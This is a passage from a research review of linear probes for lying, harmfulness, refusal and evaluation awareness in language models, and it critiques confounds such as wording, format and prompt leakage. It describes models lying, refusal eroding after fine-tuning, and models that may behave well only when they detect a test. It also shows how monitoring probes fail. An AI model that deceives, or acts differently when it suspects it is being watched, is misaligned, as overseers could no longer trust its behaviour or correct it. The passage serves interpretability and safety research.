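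Moustafa and colleagues interpret the scores of 0.14 and 0.13 as a sign that the model represents false denials in the opposite way to fabrications. Al Zami and colleagues' counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the probes respond to wording. In Llama's version of this test, 125 of 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with 135 of 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply says something like "I don't know" therefore gives an AUC of 0.916 without any activations. A probe that treated such replies as honest would score 0.084, close to the 0.12 that the benchmark's own probe scored on Llama. This is the case in the calculation above where the same words shift in opposite directions.

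Al Zami and colleagues removed this cue by keeping only replies that read "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions obtained by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. The three main directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, while the best random direction scored 0.733 on the same replies.

A direction for knowledge did better. They found it by putting the same scripted denial after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, then taking the difference of means. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, above the random directions, but only just above them on Qwen and no better than them on Gemma. Although the replies were identical, a text classifier could distinguish the two groups of training questions 95% of the time, so the direction may still reflect wording, in the questions rather than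 the answers.

### Role-play and obedience

Role-play creates another confound, because the prompt that assigns the role can reveal the label. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for lying transferred perfectly between geography, science and history in a small Qwen model. But every lie followed an invitation to play "a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected the game prompt rather than the lying.

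von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied this problem with 8,916 replies from three models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the character would believe it. In the ordinary test, true answers come from the assistant and false ones from the character. In the shared-prompt test, both answers follow the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer gives the label away.

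Another test checks whether the probe tracks truth rather than instruction-following. A prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Ordinary test | Shared prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
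| True and false facts stated by the assistant | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data consists of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, plus questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because the researchers designed this data to separate truth from obedience. The 0.98 under a shared prompt is more impressive, since the data contained no flat-earthers or physicians. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect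 on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when the answers shared a prompt.

These tests also show that a lie detector's score depends on how a lie is defined. A perfect detector of literal truth would score close to 1 on von Klinski and colleagues' shared-prompt test but close to 0 on Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set, where true statements from a "dishonest person" count as lies. A single probe can pass both tests only if it also takes the context into account.

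### One direction or several

These failures could mean either that models have no single linear representation of deception or that a general direction exists and narrow training sets miss it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the second could happen. In its experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

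With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either. With a rival, they are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of *A* for the true bit has an AUC of 1 − *A* for the required answer. In a Gemma-2-9B model that always lied to rivals, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so a score near zero doesn't show that the model no longer represents the true bit.

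The experiment has important limits. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be decoding a stored copy of it. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and a probe trained on two question templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two others in the later layers. These probes recover the fact the model is asked about, but detecting a lie also requires comparing that fact with the answer. It is also unclear whether the model uses the direction, since steering along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful in the model that always lied to rivals.

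The most informative test would leave an entire kind of lie out of the probe's training data. If training on more kinds, with the total number of examples held constant, brings the AUC on the unseen kind close to that of a probe trained on it, the lies share a direction. If the AUC improves only on the kinds in the training data, the probe is combining separate directions. Al Zami and colleagues report a partial result in which probes trained on one of six Llama datasets averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth. This suggests some shared structure, although the larger training sets may have helped.

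Their role-play directions give mixed evidence. One made from deceptive and honest characters averaged 0.916 on Llama but 0.453 on Qwen. With the false denials excluded, the best direction on Llama, at 0.936, came from sycophantic characters and included no deceptive roles. It is unclear whether sycophancy and lying share a representation in Llama or the characters share a manner of speaking.

Erasing directions would provide a second kind of evidence. After Ying and colleagues removed the general directions, they could still decode each kind of untruth with a new probe, but each new probe failed on most other kinds. So Llama contains both general and specific information, at least for the kinds of untruth in their training data. If the model uses one representation for sycophancy and other kinds of untruth, steering along a general direction learned without examples of sycophancy should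 also change sycophantic behaviour.

The corpus theories suggest a test that needs no new probes. Researchers could label samples of scams, fiction and flattery in a public corpus, estimate how each changes word frequencies, and calculate the sum of *P*(*i*) *a*ᵢ *b*ᵢ for every pair. If vocabulary determines which deception probes transfer, these sums should predict the transfer scores, including those below 0.5. If probes still transfer well between kinds of lie that share no vocabulary, the model must have computed what those lies have in common.

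## Harmful requests and refusal

Harmful requests usually have a distinctive vocabulary, unlike successful lies, which read like honest statements. News reports, court judgments, novels and safety leaflets all discuss bombs, fraud and poison, so a base model has learned from a lot of text about them. Web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains far fewer examples of assistants declining requests. The corpus theories therefore predict that a model learns a direction for harmfulness in pretraining and most of its direction for refusal in post-training.

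### What the wording gives away

Many studies take harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that word counts alone separate these two sets with an AUC of 0.992, which leaves a probe almost no room to do better. They therefore took both kinds of request from a single dataset and labeled each request by whether its recorded answers were unsafe. Word counts separated these requests with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85.

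Probes can also depend on how a dataset phrases its requests. In *False Sense of Security*, probes trained on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions were at least 98% accurate on similar data, but classified only 0% to 43% of the requests in the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks as harmful. One likely reason is that Alpaca and both benchmarks consist mostly of instructions, so the probes may have learned to tell questions from instructions. The two benchmark test sets contained only harmful requests, so the scores on them depend entirely on the cut-off and don't show whether the probes rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

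The same study replaced the dangerous part of each request with something harmless, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of the new requests as harmful, so their accuracy was only 8% to 37%. When a language model also rephrased the sentences, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Prompt length can also reveal the label. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a classifier given only the length of the prompt reached an AUC of 0.995, although the paper's probes beat a baseline of input word vectors by at least 10 percentage points in most tests.

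### Harmfulness in base models

Lee and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B on their harder set of requests. Both versions received the same tokens, including the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Probes reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94 in the base models and 0.95 to 0.98 in the post-trained ones. At the best layer of OLMo-2-7B, the AUC was 0.944 before post-training and 0.976 after it. A classifier based on word counts reaches about 0.85, so roughly three quarters of the probe's advantage over it comes from pretraining.

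Some of that advantage may still be lexical. As with toxicity, the word counter was trained on few examples, only 400 requests, so it misses rare words that the base model learned in pretraining.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, of 18 pairs of base and post-trained models. They probed what each attention module and each MLP, the part of a layer that processes tokens separately, adds to the hidden state. Harmfulness was already decodable in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve the average AUC. Lee and colleagues found a small improvement in every comparison, between 0.026 and 0.043. The results may differ because Weng and colleagues gave only the post-trained models a chat template and did not use the full hidden state for this comparison. In both studies, most of the information about harmfulness was present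 before post-training, as predicted.

### Refusals in web text

The prediction about refusal fits the evidence less well, because base models also refuse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

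Two of these models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT and may have been trained on its transcripts. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. A commenter on the post found that Pythia-12B, trained on an older public corpus, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, although in many of these answers the model only said it didn't understand or couldn't help.

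In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) counted refusals for 21% of harmful requests in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The exact rate means little, since small changes to a prompt can change a base model's answers a lot. Still, older text must contain enough people refusing things for a model to imitate them. It may have lacked the style of a chatbot's refusal. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations.

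Nobody seems to have published a count of refusals or chatbot transcripts in a pretraining corpus. The nearest figure comes from Pew Research Center, which ran an AI-text detector on almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of the pages in the July 2026 crawl that were newer than ChatGPT, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. The same archive supplies most of the pretraining text for the Olmo 3 model, with 38.7 billion documents left after filtering (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

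The 35% figure doesn't measure how common refusals are, because AI-written text such as a product description can contain none. But a tiny share would be enough for a model to learn the pattern. If one document in 100,000 contained a refusal, Olmo 3's filtered collection would have 387,000 such documents. Researchers could replace this guess with a count by searching public corpora for stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that" and comparing crawls from before and after ChatGPT's release. They would also need to include the synthetic instruction data that some developers add to pretraining.

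Developers can also add refusals on purpose, as Sam and colleagues did in their pretraining experiment. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined similar refusal dialogues with filtering, rewritten web pages and tags, and reduced the success rate of attacks on its models from 38.8% to 8.4%. The combination makes it hard to tell how much the refusals contributed. A more direct test of the corpus explanation would be to pretrain two models, one with the dialogues and one without, and compare their refusal directions before any post-training.

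### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made the idea of a refusal direction widely known. The direction is the difference between a chat model's mean hidden state for harmful instructions and its mean hidden state for harmless ones. Adding it to the hidden states makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

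In a chat model, harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in both their content and the answer that will follow, so this difference of means reflects some harmfulness as well as the upcoming refusal. In a base model that seldom refuses, the same difference reflects mostly harmfulness.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the two vectors in OLMo-3-7B, using 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. Both vectors came from layer 16, at the chat template's control token just before the assistant's answer. Their cosine similarity was 0.155. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.012, and random directions that follow the model's pattern of variation stayed below 0.070 in 95% of cases. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Noise can't explain the low similarity,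 because vectors computed from different halves of the requests agreed almost perfectly. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late checkpoints, so more pretraining did not bring the precursor closer to the refusal direction.

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with a three-dimensional moral subspace, built from moral and neutral versions of stories, fables and everyday judgements. The subspace's similarity to its final pretrained form rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Those figures compare base checkpoints with one another, whereas the refusal direction's 0.155 compares a base model with a post-trained one. The equivalent figure for the moral subspace is 0.757, because the first stage of post-training rotates it by about 40 degrees and later stages don't rotate it further. The moral subspace still persists much better than the refusal direction,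 but the difference is smaller than comparing 0.999 with 0.155 would suggest.

The measurements also use different tokens. The moral directions come from an average over the words of a text, while the refusal direction comes from a template token whose role a model learns mainly in post-training. This may explain some of the difference in persistence.

Nor does a cosine of 0.155 show that post-training discards the base model's harmfulness direction. Suppose post-training keeps that direction unchanged, with length one, and adds a perpendicular component of length *r* for the coming refusal. The similarity between the old vector and the new one is then

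1 / √(1 + *r*²),

which equals 0.155 when *r* is about 6.4. A large new component can therefore hide an old one that is fully intact. This would also explain an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues, who projected base models' hidden states onto the chat models' refusal directions and found that harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones. They concluded that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation, while Reblitz-Richardson concludes that it mostly builds a new one. Both can be right if post-training attaches a new refusal component to an inherited sense of harm.

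### Truth transfers, refusal mostly doesn't

Du and colleagues tested whether directions from base models still work after post-training, and found that truth directions do. On six sets of true and false statements, a probe trained on base Llama-3.1-8B classified the hidden states of the Instruct version about as well as the Instruct version's own probe, with differences of at most 3.8 percentage points. Steering the Instruct version with the base model's truth direction was also nearly as effective as steering it with its own.

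To test refusal, they added each version's direction to the hidden states for 100 harmless requests and counted how many were refused. The supervised version has had only the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers.

| Model that receives the direction | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Supervised version | 1% | 100% | 85% |
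| Instruct version | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Refusal directions transfer between some versions of the model. The base model's direction fails in the Instruct version but works fairly well in the supervised one, and the supervised version's direction made the Instruct version refuse 98% of harmless requests. The two post-trained models, which come from different developers, therefore share more of the refusal direction with each other than either shares with the base model.

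The comparison with truth is uneven because only the truth experiments showed the base model what kind of answer to give. Their prompt contained four worked examples ending in "TRUE" or "FALSE", whereas the refusal experiments included no example refusals. A base model prompted with a few refused requests might have a refusal direction that transfers better.

These results also count against the idea that chatbot transcripts in web text create the refusal direction during pretraining. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 are both newer than ChatGPT, yet the directions in their base versions differ greatly from those in their final versions. But in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's direction also controlled refusals in the base model. Without counts of these transcripts in each corpus, we can't tell whether the training text explains the difference.

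### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune chat models on their own data, and this can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless. The fine-tuned model might no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might separate them and answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data covered general instructions, code, maths and medicine. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

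The researchers trained probes on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions, so the results show whether the original direction still works. They read the hidden state at the last token of the request and again at the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. They measured separation as

*d*′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation within the groups.

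The table shows the median *d*′ after fine-tuning as a share of its original value. In each cell, the first number is for versions whose refusals weakened and the second for versions whose refusals held.

| What the probe separates | End of the request | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| The same, with a newly trained probe | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
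| Safe and unsafe XSTest prompts | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Long and short requests | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the AUC never fell below 0.9987, even though one version complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, harmful requests moved toward the harmless ones, and the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of them in versions whose refusals had weakened. The ranking there remained largely intact, with AUCs of at least 0.981. Across all 138 versions, those with larger increases in compliance had less separation left at this token (rank correlation −0.87).

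The last row of the table is a control, request length, which has nothing to do with harm. Separation by length also shrank at the end of the template, so fine-tuning disturbs this token in general, but separation by harmfulness tracked the loss of refusal much more closely.

The near-perfect AUCs overstate how well the probes detect harm. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca and another instruction set, so the probes could be separating them largely by vocabulary and style. On requests from other sources, the original models' probes scored only 0.83 to 0.96. XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and the probes kept 96% of their separation on it, which is better evidence that the surviving signal reflects more than alarming vocabulary.

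The two positions also suit different uses. With its original cut-off, the probe at the end of the request flagged 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources. The probe at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of them, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse by mistake. This second probe seems to measure how inclined the model is to refuse, even when refusing is a mistake. Among harmful requests to the same fine-tuned model, its scores partly predicted which requests the model would answer, with median AUCs of 0.70 to 0.96 across models. At the end of the request, answered and refused requests looked similar.

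### What a refusal depends on

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The change at the end of the template could cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them. But harmfulness can be decodable in a model that rarely acts on it, so the link between decodability and behavior needs to be measured separately.

Weng and colleagues measured that step with lists of words that typically begin a refusal or a compliant answer. If *z* is the score that the output layer gives a word, the evidence for refusal in a hidden state is

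log Σ exp(*z* of refusal words) − log Σ exp(*z* of compliance words).

This is the log-odds of starting the answer with one kind of word instead of the other. Training a model to begin with "I can't" after harmful requests therefore has to change the hidden state just before the answer, but it doesn't have to change how the model represents harm. In all 18 pairs, post-training increased the refusal evidence the MLPs added for harmful requests relative to harmless ones. The median share of positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

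In six models that reason before answering, harmfulness stayed decodable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs added little evidence for refusal until the answer began. Some of this delay comes from the measure, since "sorry" is an unlikely next word during reasoning even if the model later refuses.

Weng and colleagues also changed the output of earlier attention modules, which shifted the evidence for refusal. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift, which suggests that the MLPs turn information gathered by attention into a refusal.

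Reblitz-Richardson tested which information refusal depends on by copying parts of the internal activations between paired, similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. In OLMo-3, copying only the 16 leading moral directions reproduced 24% of the full effect on the refusal direction, but 66% of the effect on the direction for moral judgements. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model thus appears to depend on a narrow signal of harm, even though the model represents much more about right and wrong. With only 42 pairs, the evidence for a gap between refusal and judgement is weak, and the 95% interval for a closely related difference includes zero.

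The same test on Llama-3.1-8B gave 85% for refusal and 79% for moral judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content much more broadly. A probe for moral content can't reveal this difference between the models.

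## Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that can tell the difference might behave well only in tests. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) cites an earlier study in which open models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when their written reasoning mentioned a possible test. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, so researchers also look for signs of detection in its hidden states.

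### Tests in the training text

Exams, quizzes and textbook exercises are common in pretraining text, and lettered options and phrases like "Which of the following" make their layout easy to recognise. Some developers add more. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into the last 50 billion tokens of base-model training so that their models would know the format.

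The layout also strongly affects the next word. An answer letter is very likely after a multiple-choice question and very unlikely after a casual message, so the last hidden state should shift strongly, as it did with the tag for harmful text. But the right letter is the same whether an examiner or a curious reader asks the question, so next-word training rewards a model little for distinguishing them. Few texts have "this conversation is a test of an AI" as their hidden variable. The corpus theories therefore predict a strong direction for test format and a weak one for the abstract concept of being tested.

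The growing literature about AI testing could change this. Tice and colleagues used a filter for documents about AI or sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The filter was deliberately broad, so that figure doesn't estimate how much text concerns AI testing. Removing the flagged documents lowered the rate at which base models chose the worse of two actions from 45% to 31%. Adding about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered data lowered it to 9%.

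However, Tice and colleagues measured choices and trained no probes. Articles about AI testing also differ from the tests themselves. An article contains words like "benchmark" and "evaluator", while a test item might be a plain question about chemistry. Word counts from such articles should produce a direction for the topic of AI testing. To connect that topic with the chemistry question, a model also has to learn that questions formatted like it often come from benchmarks.

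### The first probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported the first probing results, for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They asked the model whether it was being tested and took the difference between its activations at the two possible answers. This direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones in the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) with an AUC of 0.816. Prompt length scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, but these are weak baselines because neither uses the words in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best of 80 layers on the same prompts, which inflates the probe's score. Some errors suggested that the probe relied on format, since it classified real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

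*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to models of many sizes and concluded that larger models are more aware of being evaluated. Manek (2026) disputes this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Among 11 models, AUCs ranged from 0.586 to 0.873, and in the Gemma 2 family they fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as size increased.

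In the two largest Qwen 2.5 models, the probes worked best in the first few layers. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. A simpler explanation is that these probes detect vocabulary. As Manek describes the set-up, the best probe for the 14-billion-parameter model uses the input to the first of its 48 layers, before any token has received information from another. That probe averages over tokens, so its AUC of 0.754 comes from averaged input word vectors, which usually serve as a lexical baseline.

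### Varying format and context separately

In most of this work, the tests look like benchmarks and the ordinary prompts look like chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built four groups of prompts, with tests and ordinary prompts each in both benchmark and casual format. The tests in benchmark format come from MMLU and two sets of school science and maths problems. The ordinary prompts in casual format are first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. For ordinary prompts in benchmark format, a language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The tests in casual format are the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

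Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Standard training uses only the first and third groups in the table, where format and context always match. Paired training uses all four groups, so format no longer predicts the label. The last two columns give the share of prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual training | Paired training |
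|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

After the usual training, the probe classified messages almost entirely by format rather than context. Its error rate on rewritten messages was 94.3–94.6% at all five layers with published results, from layer 8 to layer 31. With paired training, the error rate was 4.8–7.2%.

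Length can't explain the collapse. Benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the original ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of messages for each bin, ending with 1,076 prompts of each kind. Formal language doesn't explain the collapse either. When the language model rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but kept their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. When the rewritten messages had both an academic tone and a benchmark format, it classified 88% to 91% as tests.

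Some of the first rewrites already contained an answer, which hid part of the format effect. Removing these answers raised the share of rewritten messages that the probe classified as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

### What paired training finds

The paired probe seems to contradict the prediction that the concept has only a weak direction, because it works about as well as the original probe and doesn't depend on format. Devbunova concludes that it learns the underlying concept. But the prompts still differ in ways other than format. Both groups of ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT, so the probe could be detecting the topics that people bring to ChatGPT. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing a model.

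Four sources are also easy to separate. If the mean hidden states of the four groups are linearly independent, then for any two of them, some direction scores those two means +1 and the other two −1. A probe might therefore succeed even with meaningless labels. A control like Hewitt and Liang's random tags would group benchmark questions with ShareGPT messages, and the other two sources together. If the probe did equally well on these labels, its success with the real ones would show only that the sources differ. Devbunova's test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so testing on a fifth source would also help.

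In the one result on new sources, the paired probe classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. Many of these are requests that a real user could have sent, so their text may not show that they are tests. Still, missing all of them means the probe hasn't learned to recognise tests in general.

Better data would match the tasks as well as the format. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's everyday work with a coding agent. Comparing tests with these records helps separate awareness due to an unusual task from awareness due to an artificial environment.

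### Evidence from 37 models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) first asked 37 open models directly whether conversations came from tests. The best AUC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, the best AUC fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it called nearly everything in benchmark format a test. So the models' answers depend on format, much as Devbunova's first probe did.

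Nayan and colleagues argue that the hidden states contain a more robust signal. They trained a logistic regression probe on SAD prompts in that Gemma model and tested it on altered versions. The model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or above. However, each alteration adds the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in JSON or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. The probe can still use any difference in format between the original test prompts and ordinary prompts, so the alterations don't separate format from context.

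A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance on the same prompts. Nayan and colleagues say this rules out leakage between the training and test items, but leakage could produce the same contrast, because logistic regression can memorise far more than a difference of means. A better reason to discount leakage is that they describe the test prompts as held out.

Their probes on Devbunova's prompts are more relevant. For ten Gemma models, they built directions from separate contrastive prompts and never trained on the four groups. The best layers reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.75, which suggests some signal beyond format. But the average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, and they again chose the best layer on the test data. They also broke down the hidden states of the smallest Gemma 3 model into simpler components. Most of the components that differed strongly between tests and ordinary use responded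 to formatting.

Steering gives mixed evidence about what such a direction represents. Nayan and colleagues added one at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering toward "evaluation" reduced the model's AUC for recognising test conversations from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector left it at 0.685. Steering away from "evaluation" lowered the AUC to 0.601, but the random vector lowered it almost as much, to 0.608. Steering toward "evaluation" also made harmful requests succeed 7.5 percentage points more often. Models refuse more often when their reasoning mentions a test, so if the direction represented "I am being tested", steering toward it would probably have increased refusals.

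The title's claim rests on correlations between six measures of awareness, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. A model's ability to recognise test conversations correlated at −0.18 with its score on Devbunova's prompts and at −0.11 with its probe score. Weak correlations are unsurprising even if the measures share a cause, because there were only 32 to 36 models and most scored near chance on Devbunova's prompts. The results do show that one score can't be used as a substitute for another.

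### A direction from matched prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) avoided the format confound in training by using 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one introduces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token. They tested it on real user messages and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer had an AUC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

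This is the clearest evidence of a signal that doesn't come from training on benchmark formats, but the test prompts still differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think the matched pairs make it unlikely that surface features dominate the direction, though co-occurrence theories give a reason to doubt this. "Evaluator" appears near the vocabulary of exams and assessments, so its direction should overlap with theirs, as "December" overlaps with "Christmas" in the compressed autoencoder. A probe built from the word could then respond to test-like language without any inference about the purpose of the conversation. Projecting averaged static embeddings onto the difference between the two introductions would show how much of the AUC test-like language explains.

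The direction is also unstable. In the Olmo models, the AUC falls below 0.5 at several layers, so the probe ranks ordinary messages as more test-like than the tests. In the Nemotron model, averaging over all tokens gives an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. A cut-off chosen on two other benchmarks does worse than chance there, because the sign of the difference between tests and ordinary messages depends on the benchmark.

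### From pretraining to post-training

Heidari and colleagues also followed the direction through the training of Olmo 3. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt, and the separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. The base and post-trained directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. This overlap is far larger than for refusal, and it makes sense if the direction reflects the meanings of "evaluator" and "user", which a base model learns from ordinary text.

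Bharadwaj and Kirk found that only about 1.2% of the base model's readable chains of thought mentioned a possible test. The fine-tuning data included example answers to 6,735 safety prompts, written by another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of these answers mentioned one. Fine-tuning therefore supplies many texts in which the possibility of a test affects the words, and corpus theories would predict a stronger direction afterwards. Fine-tuning also changes much else, so checking this prediction properly would require repeating the fine-tuning without the answers that mention a test.

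The next stage, preference training, reduced how often the model mentioned tests, and only 8% of the preferred answers mentioned them. Yet the directions after the two stages had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Heidari and colleagues also found almost no relation between the probe's score for a prompt and whether the model's answer mentioned a test. But at least 93.9% of answers showed no sign of awareness, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict.

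### A weak direction or none

Devbunova doesn't claim that evaluation awareness is absent, and a short calculation shows why the first probe's failure couldn't establish that. Let *c* be +1 for a test and −1 for ordinary use, and let *f* be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for casual format. Suppose the hidden state is

*h* = α *c* *v*₁ + β *f* *v*₂,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are perpendicular and have length one. In the usual training data, *c* always equals *f*. The difference of means then points along α*v*₁ + β*v*₂, and a new prompt gets the score

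α² *c* + β² *f*.

If β is three times α, the scores in units of α² are 10 for benchmark questions, 8 for rewritten user messages, −8 for casual tests and −10 for ordinary messages. With a cut-off at zero, the probe classifies everything in benchmark format as a test and everything else as ordinary use, as Devbunova found. Context is still perfectly decodable in this example, because in balanced data the format terms cancel and the difference of means points along *v*₁, which separates tests from ordinary use in either format.

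With α = 0, the scores would be 9, 9, −9 and −9, and the same cut-off would give the same classifications. The collapse therefore shows that format is stronger than context in the hidden states, as the corpus theories predict, but it doesn't show whether the context direction is weak or missing. Comparing scores within a single format could show which. If the first probe ranks real benchmark questions above rewritten user messages, its direction contains more than format. Testing it on a new set of benchmark-style questions from real users would then show whether the rest is context or just the style of the rewrites.
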